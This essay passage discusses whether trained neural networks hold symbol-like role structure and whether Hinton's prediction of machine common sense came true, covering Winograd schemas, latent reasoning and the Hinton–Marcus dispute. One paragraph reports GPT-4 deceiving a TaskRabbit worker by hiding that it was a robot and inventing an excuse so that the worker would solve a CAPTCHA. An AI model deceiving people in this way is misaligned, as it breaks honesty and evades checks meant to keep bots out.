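Smolensky's construction proves that vectors can have this structure, but whether ordinary networks learn it has to be tested. In *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*, Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder and decoder on a small artificial language for symbols in roles. Replacing one symbol-role pair with another moved the vector nearly the same distance in nearly the same direction, whatever the other pair in the expression was. Role binding predicts this result, but the experiment used a toy language designed around roles.

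### The search for roles inside trained networks

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested networks, including LLMs, that were not designed around roles. They guessed which roles a network might use, then trained a role-binding formula to approximate the network's vectors. The formula can adjust the vectors for words and roles, and it can stretch, rotate and shift their combined sum, but it has no layers and no other way to combine words. They then replaced the network's own vectors with the approximations and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

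Their simplest case was a recurrent encoder and decoder trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. It had the same general design as the 2014 translation network. They trained ten copies, and all ten reversed new lists perfectly. When the decoders were given imitations in which each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, even the worst of the ten copies gave the right answer 99.98% of the time.

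The schemes that failed make this more convincing. Counting positions from the left alone did poorly, while counting from the right alone did nearly as well as using both, which makes sense for reversal. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order of the list, also did poorly. Describing each letter by its neighbors did worse even though it used 729 roles instead of 21, so having more adjustable numbers evidently isn't enough to make the formula fit.

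McCoy and colleagues then tested seven LLMs: Gemma, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen, OLMo and Llama. They looked at the vector for the period at the end of a sentence, because that is the first point at which an LLM has read the whole sentence. A separately trained decoder recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" from that one vector without error. For sentences with more varied grammar, it usually recovered more than half word for word. This is a better reply to Mooney than the cramming experiment, because the LLMs produced these vectors just by reading.

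The role-binding imitations worked in all seven models. For complex sentences, they worked better than the original vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the decoder recovered 96% of the sentences from the imitations and 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have the role structure in a noisy form, and that the role-binding formula removes the noise. However, the roles that worked best were positions in the word order, not grammatical functions, and a record of word order does not amount to a logical formula.

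The vectors in GPT-OSS reflected grammar when the model had to use its input to do a task. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, and replaced its vectors for the input at every layer with imitations. Task-specific roles such as "adjective modifying the object" now fitted best. With the imitations, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task.

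### Moving an adjective from one noun to another

Even a good imitation might not show whether GPT-OSS uses the individual parts, so McCoy and colleagues edited them. Starting with "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part for "polite" as an object adjective and added the part for "polite" as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had been given "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change the sentence to the present tense, these edits succeeded 98.0% of the time for moving an adjective, 95.8% for a whole relative clause, and 89.2% for a prepositional phrase.

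Edits to content also worked. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model changed its answer from −14 to −34, and arithmetic edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

Replacing a word worked almost as well when the researchers changed only that word's vector. Moving a word to a new role mostly required changing the vectors of other words too. So in GPT-OSS, the structure of a sentence is spread over many vectors, which is another reason not to look for the thought in any one of them.

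They also checked whether the model combines words with roles systematically or has just learned a separate vector for every pair. They fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, then tested it on inputs containing those pairs. If the pairs had nothing in common, the formula would do no better than chance, which is one in six with three missing pairs. It did much better than chance in nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

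The study has real limits, most of which McCoy and colleagues state themselves:

- The researchers choose the candidate roles, and a successful fit shows that *some* role structure works, not which one the network uses.
- They describe the finished vectors, not how the network computes them or later processes them.
- They examined only GPT-OSS in depth, on short, template-like inputs that a simple symbolic program could also handle. Most real language is messier.
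- Networks often fail on familiar words in new positions. One that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may stumble when it is the object, which is surprising if its vectors are so well organized.

### What the roles mean for Hinton's argument

These results support Hinton's claim that vectors are an adequate medium for thought. The LLMs learned their vectors from text, without being given symbols or grammatical rules to think with, and those vectors represent who did what to whom well enough that researchers can rearrange it by editing the vectors. Each edit changes every number in a vector slightly, so no single number stands for "polite", as Hinton would expect of a pattern of activity.

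The GPT-OSS findings count against Hinton's further claim that thoughts are nothing like symbolic expressions. He had argued that strings of symbols going in and out give no reason to expect symbols in between. But what GPT-OSS has in between behaves a lot like symbols, with separate parts that fill roles and keep their identity when they move from one role to another. The claim on the 2017 slide that sentences were "not even the shadows of thoughts" looks especially overstated for a system whose vector at a period often contains the preceding sentence verbatim.

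The result doesn't fully support Fodor and Pylyshyn either, because the edits succeed 90% of the time, while replacing a part in a true symbol system always works. McCoy and colleagues favor the view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. They think the deviations may be useful, for example by letting a model combine strict structure with statistical judgment. Hinton could fairly add that the structure was learned, not built in, and that an LLM trained on human sentences may pick up sentence-like structure that a brain doesn't need. The study didn't measure brains, so his claim about human thought remains open.

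### Reasoning without writing words

Latent reasoning in LLMs is a fairly direct descendant of Hinton's account of reasoning as a sequence of vectors. LLMs commonly reason by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The model converts its hidden state into one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. In latent reasoning, the model skips this conversion. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two such systems, Coconut and CODI, which use the hidden state itself as the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words and gives its answer.

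According to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026), a major ability of models is compressing a written chain of reasoning into far fewer internal states while keeping its value for solving problems. Existing methods typically use only around ten such states, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) presents PLaT, a newer design that lets the number of steps vary with the problem and adds a decoder that can put the hidden states into words for inspection. PLaT's designers regard language as a mere projection of richer thought, which is very close to Hinton's view.

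This is the best engineering evidence that a sequence of vectors can do some of the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that reasoning never needed words, because both Coconut and CODI learned from written reasoning. Coconut's training gradually replaces pieces of a written chain of reasoning with hidden states, and CODI's compresses written explanations into them. A right answer also doesn't show that each vector was a step in an argument. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that training does not directly supervise the intermediate vectors, so researchers have to probe and alter them to find out what they contribute.

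### Concepts, propositions and beliefs

Most of this evidence concerns what a vector represents, but a thought in the ordinary sense involves more. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from propositions, such as that the bridge is large, and from attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing them. In practice, a machine that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, though the proposition is the same.

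The evidence gets weaker at each stage. It is good for concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the vectors of a Claude model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The role-binding results extend this to something like propositions. But when GPT-OSS puts "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, it represents what the sentence expresses without believing or disbelieving it.

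Some experiments come closer to showing that vectors can hold beliefs. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers could tell from the vectors whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the vectors to change a piece's color, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The vectors guided the network's actions, which is much of what a belief does. Attempts to edit an LLM's beliefs have been less reliable. After one edit, a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and recommended flying there to see it, but didn't name the tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

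Chalmers also distinguishes a judgment that is active now from a standing belief, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, he suggests, the active judgment would be in the activity and the standing belief in the connection strengths. A thought vector could therefore hold at most the active judgment. He doesn't think either kind requires a language of thought, so his view doesn't rule out Hinton's vectors holding beliefs. There is less evidence about goals, because a probe like the one used for Othello has to be trained against known facts, such as where the pieces are, and nobody has an independent record of a network's goals.

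## Did machines get common sense within the decade?

Hinton's forecast was about everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase smaller than itself. A network can represent who stopped whom and still lack this knowledge, so the evidence about roles in vectors can't show whether he was right. That depends on what machines could do by about May 2025 and on what counts as common sense.

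### What would count as success

Hinton named no test, but he was talking about machines that understand documents and hold conversations, so a fair test can consist of questions in words. Answering them should require everyday knowledge that the questions don't supply, and the machine should not have been trained on similar ones. The questions should cover many parts of life, and people should take the same test for comparison, because they make mistakes too. Most people would include handling real objects in common sense, but that is a stricter requirement, and a forecast about conversation can come true without it.

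In 2014, Hinton said which abilities would impress him. According to KDnuggets, he thought answering questions about pictures was a better form of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Programs that shuffle words without understanding them, such as the 1960s chatbot Eliza, often fool people, who read meaning into the replies. He also said he would be disappointed if, five years later, no machine could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened. These are sensible tests, but he gave no pass mark for either, although he had asked his critics for something clearly decidable.

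### Winograd sentences

Some of those critics had already designed a test with a pass mark. Hector Levesque, a Toronto computer scientist and a friend of Hinton's who favors symbolic methods, suggested it in 2011. Ernest Davis, Leora Morgenstern, Charles Ortiz and Gary Marcus then developed it, according to the group Commonsense Reasoning. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, offered it as an alternative to the Turing test. It consists of pairs of sentences such as these:

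- The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big.
- The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, although the grammar is identical. Readers know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. The trophy is going into the suitcase, so "too big" must describe the trophy and "too small" must describe the suitcase. People make this inference so quickly that they rarely notice the pronoun was ambiguous.

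*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test's designers tried to block shortcuts. They ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the nearest noun, will therefore be right about half the time, compared with about 95% for people.

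A translator working into French must choose between "il" for the trophy and "elle" for the suitcase, because "trophée" is masculine and "valise" is feminine. Hinton made this point in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson.

An undated tally, *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, covers 37 such pairs in which the programs' translations contained a gendered pronoun. Google Translate got both sentences right in only three pairs, while tossing a coin for every pronoun would get both right in about nine. The most likely explanation is that Google Translate usually chose the same gender for both sentences, regardless of the one word that should have determined it.

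### How the scores rose

The organizers held the contest only once, in 2016. They started with 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, which are easier to collect than proper Winograd pairs. None of the six systems did much better than chance. The 2018 and 2019 scores are for the standard collection of Winograd sentences, in versions of 285 and 273 sentences respectively. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives the 2018 score, and Kocijan and colleagues give the others.

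| Year | System | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 58% |
| 2018 | First system above chance on the standard collection | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Language model with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with extra training on similar sentences | 90.1% |

Accuracy rose from little better than guessing to nearly human in about a year and a half, less than five years into Hinton's decade. If the critics' test had been the agreed criterion, he would have had a strong case that his forecast had come true early.

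Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, agree that machines beat the test but deny that they acquired common sense. This looks like the behavior Hinton had complained about on Reddit, but critics had raised the objection before any system did well. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the contest would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever", and others gave similar warnings.

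Some of their specific doubts are stronger than others. Word association solves 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody must get "it" repaired. A model can pick "roof" simply because that word appears with "repaired" far more often than "tree" does. But word association can't explain much of RoBERTa's 90.1% score, because even if RoBERTa got all 37 of these sentences right, it must also have got about 89% of the others right.

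Scoring single sentences is also lenient. A system that gets 90% of sentences right could get both sentences right in only 80% of pairs, if each mistake fell in a different pair. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which language models did significantly worse after researchers corrected the scoring and training and accounted for leftover clues. They add that models which pick the right noun often can't pick the right explanation for it.

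The doubt about transfer is more serious. A model with extra training on pronouns may use the fact that big things don't fit into small ones only to resolve pronouns. A person with common sense also uses it to follow a story about packing, load a van, or see why an article won't fit on a page. The sentences also leave out a lot of everyday life. They barely touch on crafts or farming, and only one involves what one person knows about another's beliefs. Kocijan and colleagues wanted longer tasks with free-form answers, such as questions about a whole document or a new job explained in words.

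They concede that the experiments on corrected scoring covered only models with task-specific training, not the newer ones that learn from text alone. So by 2022 the Winograd results showed that machines could achieve one narrow use of everyday knowledge, but did not settle whether they had the rest of it.

### Hinton's own verdict, 2020 to 2023

In October 2020, halfway through the decade, Hinton agreed that common sense was one of the very important things still to achieve, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). He said that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, clearly understood a lot, but that it wasn't clear how much. He found a robot more convincing, because if it opens a drawer, takes out a block and reports having done so, it is hard to say that it doesn't understand what it is doing.

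In an interview that AIhub published in February 2022, Hinton said "the fact they can't deal properly with Winograd sentences" showed that networks didn't understand things as people do, though they could do some of them. This seems odd, because more than two years earlier RoBERTa had scored 90% on such sentences. He may not have had that result in mind, or he may have been thinking of translation, since his example was the French pronoun. Either way, he judged networks more strictly than the published scores required. He also said that once networks could handle such sentences, it would be quite hard to say they didn't understand.

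By October 2023 he was sure. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023), he gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a puzzle. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should he do if he wants every room to be white in two years?

The solution requires a small plan. Only the blue rooms need painting, because the white ones are already right and the yellow ones will turn white before the deadline. GPT-4 gave this answer, with a note that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources. Its response also included a warning that the color might be off when the old yellow faded, which Hinton said he hadn't thought of. When asked whether GPT-4 understands, he said it "definitely" does.

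This comes much closer to what Kocijan and colleagues had asked for. GPT-4 had to compose an answer instead of choosing between two nouns, and its answer included a practical consideration that the question didn't mention. But this was only one puzzle, and Hinton chose it himself. Although the success is good evidence that a machine can make an everyday inference, it is poor evidence of how often a machine will do so.

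There is also evidence on whether GPT-4 had the social knowledge missing from the Winograd sentences. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright describes how GPT-4 tried to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When prompted to explain its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. Wright argues that it must have known the worker would probably refuse if told the truth. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported shortly before that GPT-4 could model what other people are thinking. The episode is worrying as evidence about honesty, but planning a plausible lie takes some common sense about people.

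### The position in May 2025

On 20 May 2025, almost exactly ten years after the *Guardian* interview, Business Today (2025) reported that GPT-4 had failed Hinton's riddle about someone called Sally. Hinton was surprised that GPT-4 "still screws up on that" and called it a not very good expert at everything.

GPT-4's failure is weaker evidence of a missed deadline than its date suggests, because the model was then two years old. After the interview aired, users reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered correctly. A forecast of what machines *will* be able to do should be judged by the best machines, not by every machine still in use. Still, a system that could plan how to paint a house but then failed a riddle lacked the consistent competence that people expect of each other.

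If common sense means usually making the everyday inferences that a conversation requires, the painting puzzle and the Winograd scores suggest that machines had it by the deadline, perhaps as early as 2023. If it means being as hard to fool as an ordinary person, a few puzzles can't show whether machines had it. That would require testing both people and the best machines of May 2025 on a broad set of everyday questions.

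### Where Hinton and his critics part

In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, written in early 2024, Marcus argued that LLMs lack true common sense. He said they approximate well because they have seen so much text, but that their understanding is superficial at best. His favorite example was ChatGPT's false claim that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He guessed that the model had confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

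Hinton replied to such examples that people make things up all the time too. Marcus answered that people misremember where they left their keys, but they don't invent a chicken for a stranger except as a joke. He is right that these are different kinds of error. However, the chicken is a rather weak example of missing common sense, since a professor could keep one, and the problem was that the model couldn't detect whether it had the relevant information.

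The disagreement is partly about averages and worst cases. Suppose a machine makes the right everyday inference 95% of the time, which is roughly how well people do on Winograd sentences. If a job takes ten such inferences and the errors are independent, the machine will finish without a mistake only about 60% of the time. People notice and correct many of their own mistakes, so two systems with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Hinton's demonstrations of what a model can do at its best and Marcus's collections of failures don't show how often models fail.

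They also disagree about what evidence could settle the question. Hinton told AIhub that he would trust a machine to recognize a handwritten 2 for the same reason he would trust a person, because it had recognized a lot of them. He said that looking inside the brain or asking for an explanation wouldn't help. Marcus thinks the mechanism matters, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. The recipe for common sense that he and Davis published in 2019 starts with systems that represent time, space, causality, objects and people, then adds ways to reason about them. A test score alone couldn't show that a machine meets this standard. The standard is scientifically reasonable, but the 2015 forecast was about what machines would be able to do.

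The critics' strongest argument concerns physical action. Kocijan and colleagues pointed out that AI was more likely to fail conspicuously when dealing with a pot knocked off a counter than with the question of whether machines can be conscious. They also thought that robots had an extremely limited understanding of their surroundings. A model can explain why the trophy won't fit in the suitcase without being able to look at a shelf of trophies and pack them. This objection is hard to dismiss as irrelevant to Hinton's forecast because his own examples of convincing evidence include a video and a robot with a drawer.

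According to Marcus, Yann LeCun had come to share his view of LLMs by late 2023 and had publicly argued the point with Hinton. LeCun co-wrote the 2015 *Nature* paper that defended vectors against inner symbols. One can doubt that LLMs have common sense without giving up vectors, so LeCun's change of mind is at most evidence against Hinton's forecast.

The critics' Henrietta and Sally examples are too old to show what the models of late 2026 get wrong. According to users, OpenAI's newer models could already solve the Sally riddle in May 2025. Marcus may still be right about reliability, but his argument needs recent examples of failure, and preferably a failure rate on ordinary tasks compared with people's.

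### Would success vindicate thought vectors?

The Winograd contest is useful here because different methods attempted the same problem. Kocijan and colleagues sort the attempts into three groups:

- Systems with explicit rules and facts, often supplemented by web searches. In 2016 most contestants used hand-supplied knowledge, and their programs did no better than chance on new examples.
- Neural networks that used word vectors or a recurrent network to read the sentence. The best entry of 2016, with its 58%, was a neural network. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that this group lacked the ability to reason.
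- Large language models, which first learned from huge amounts of text and often had extra training on similar sentences. Only these came near human accuracy.

The recurrent networks were the most similar to the translation network behind Hinton's claim, and they failed. The successful language models also computed with vectors, so vectors alone can't explain the difference. In the meantime, researchers built much larger networks, used far more text, and added attention and further training. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, about 450 times as many as each of Google's 2014 translation networks.

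Hinton said much the same to MIT Technology Review in 2020. He called the transformer, the attention-based design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, a conceptual breakthrough because it derives very good vectors for word meanings. He expected to need "a bunch more breakthroughs like that", particularly to implement reasoning with vectors, along with a massive increase in scale. He sounded much less confident than in 2015. Wright's judgment in Fortune that the power of LLMs was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's early approach seems about right.

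Hinton was too pessimistic about scale when he expected human-level understanding to require human-level resources. In 2023 he told CBS News that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any person. If he based his ten-year forecast on hardware catching up with the brain, his reasoning was partly wrong even though the date was close.

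The comparison still favors Hinton over the symbolic side. The people who believed that common sense required explicit knowledge and rules designed the test and had several years' start, but their systems barely beat chance. Machines that compute with vectors came close to human accuracy on it without anybody writing down that big things don't fit into small ones. This supports the claim that vectors are good enough for everyday inference, but it doesn't show that only vectors could work. Many LLMs now do their harder reasoning by writing out the steps in words, and Hinton had expected to find words only at the input and the output.
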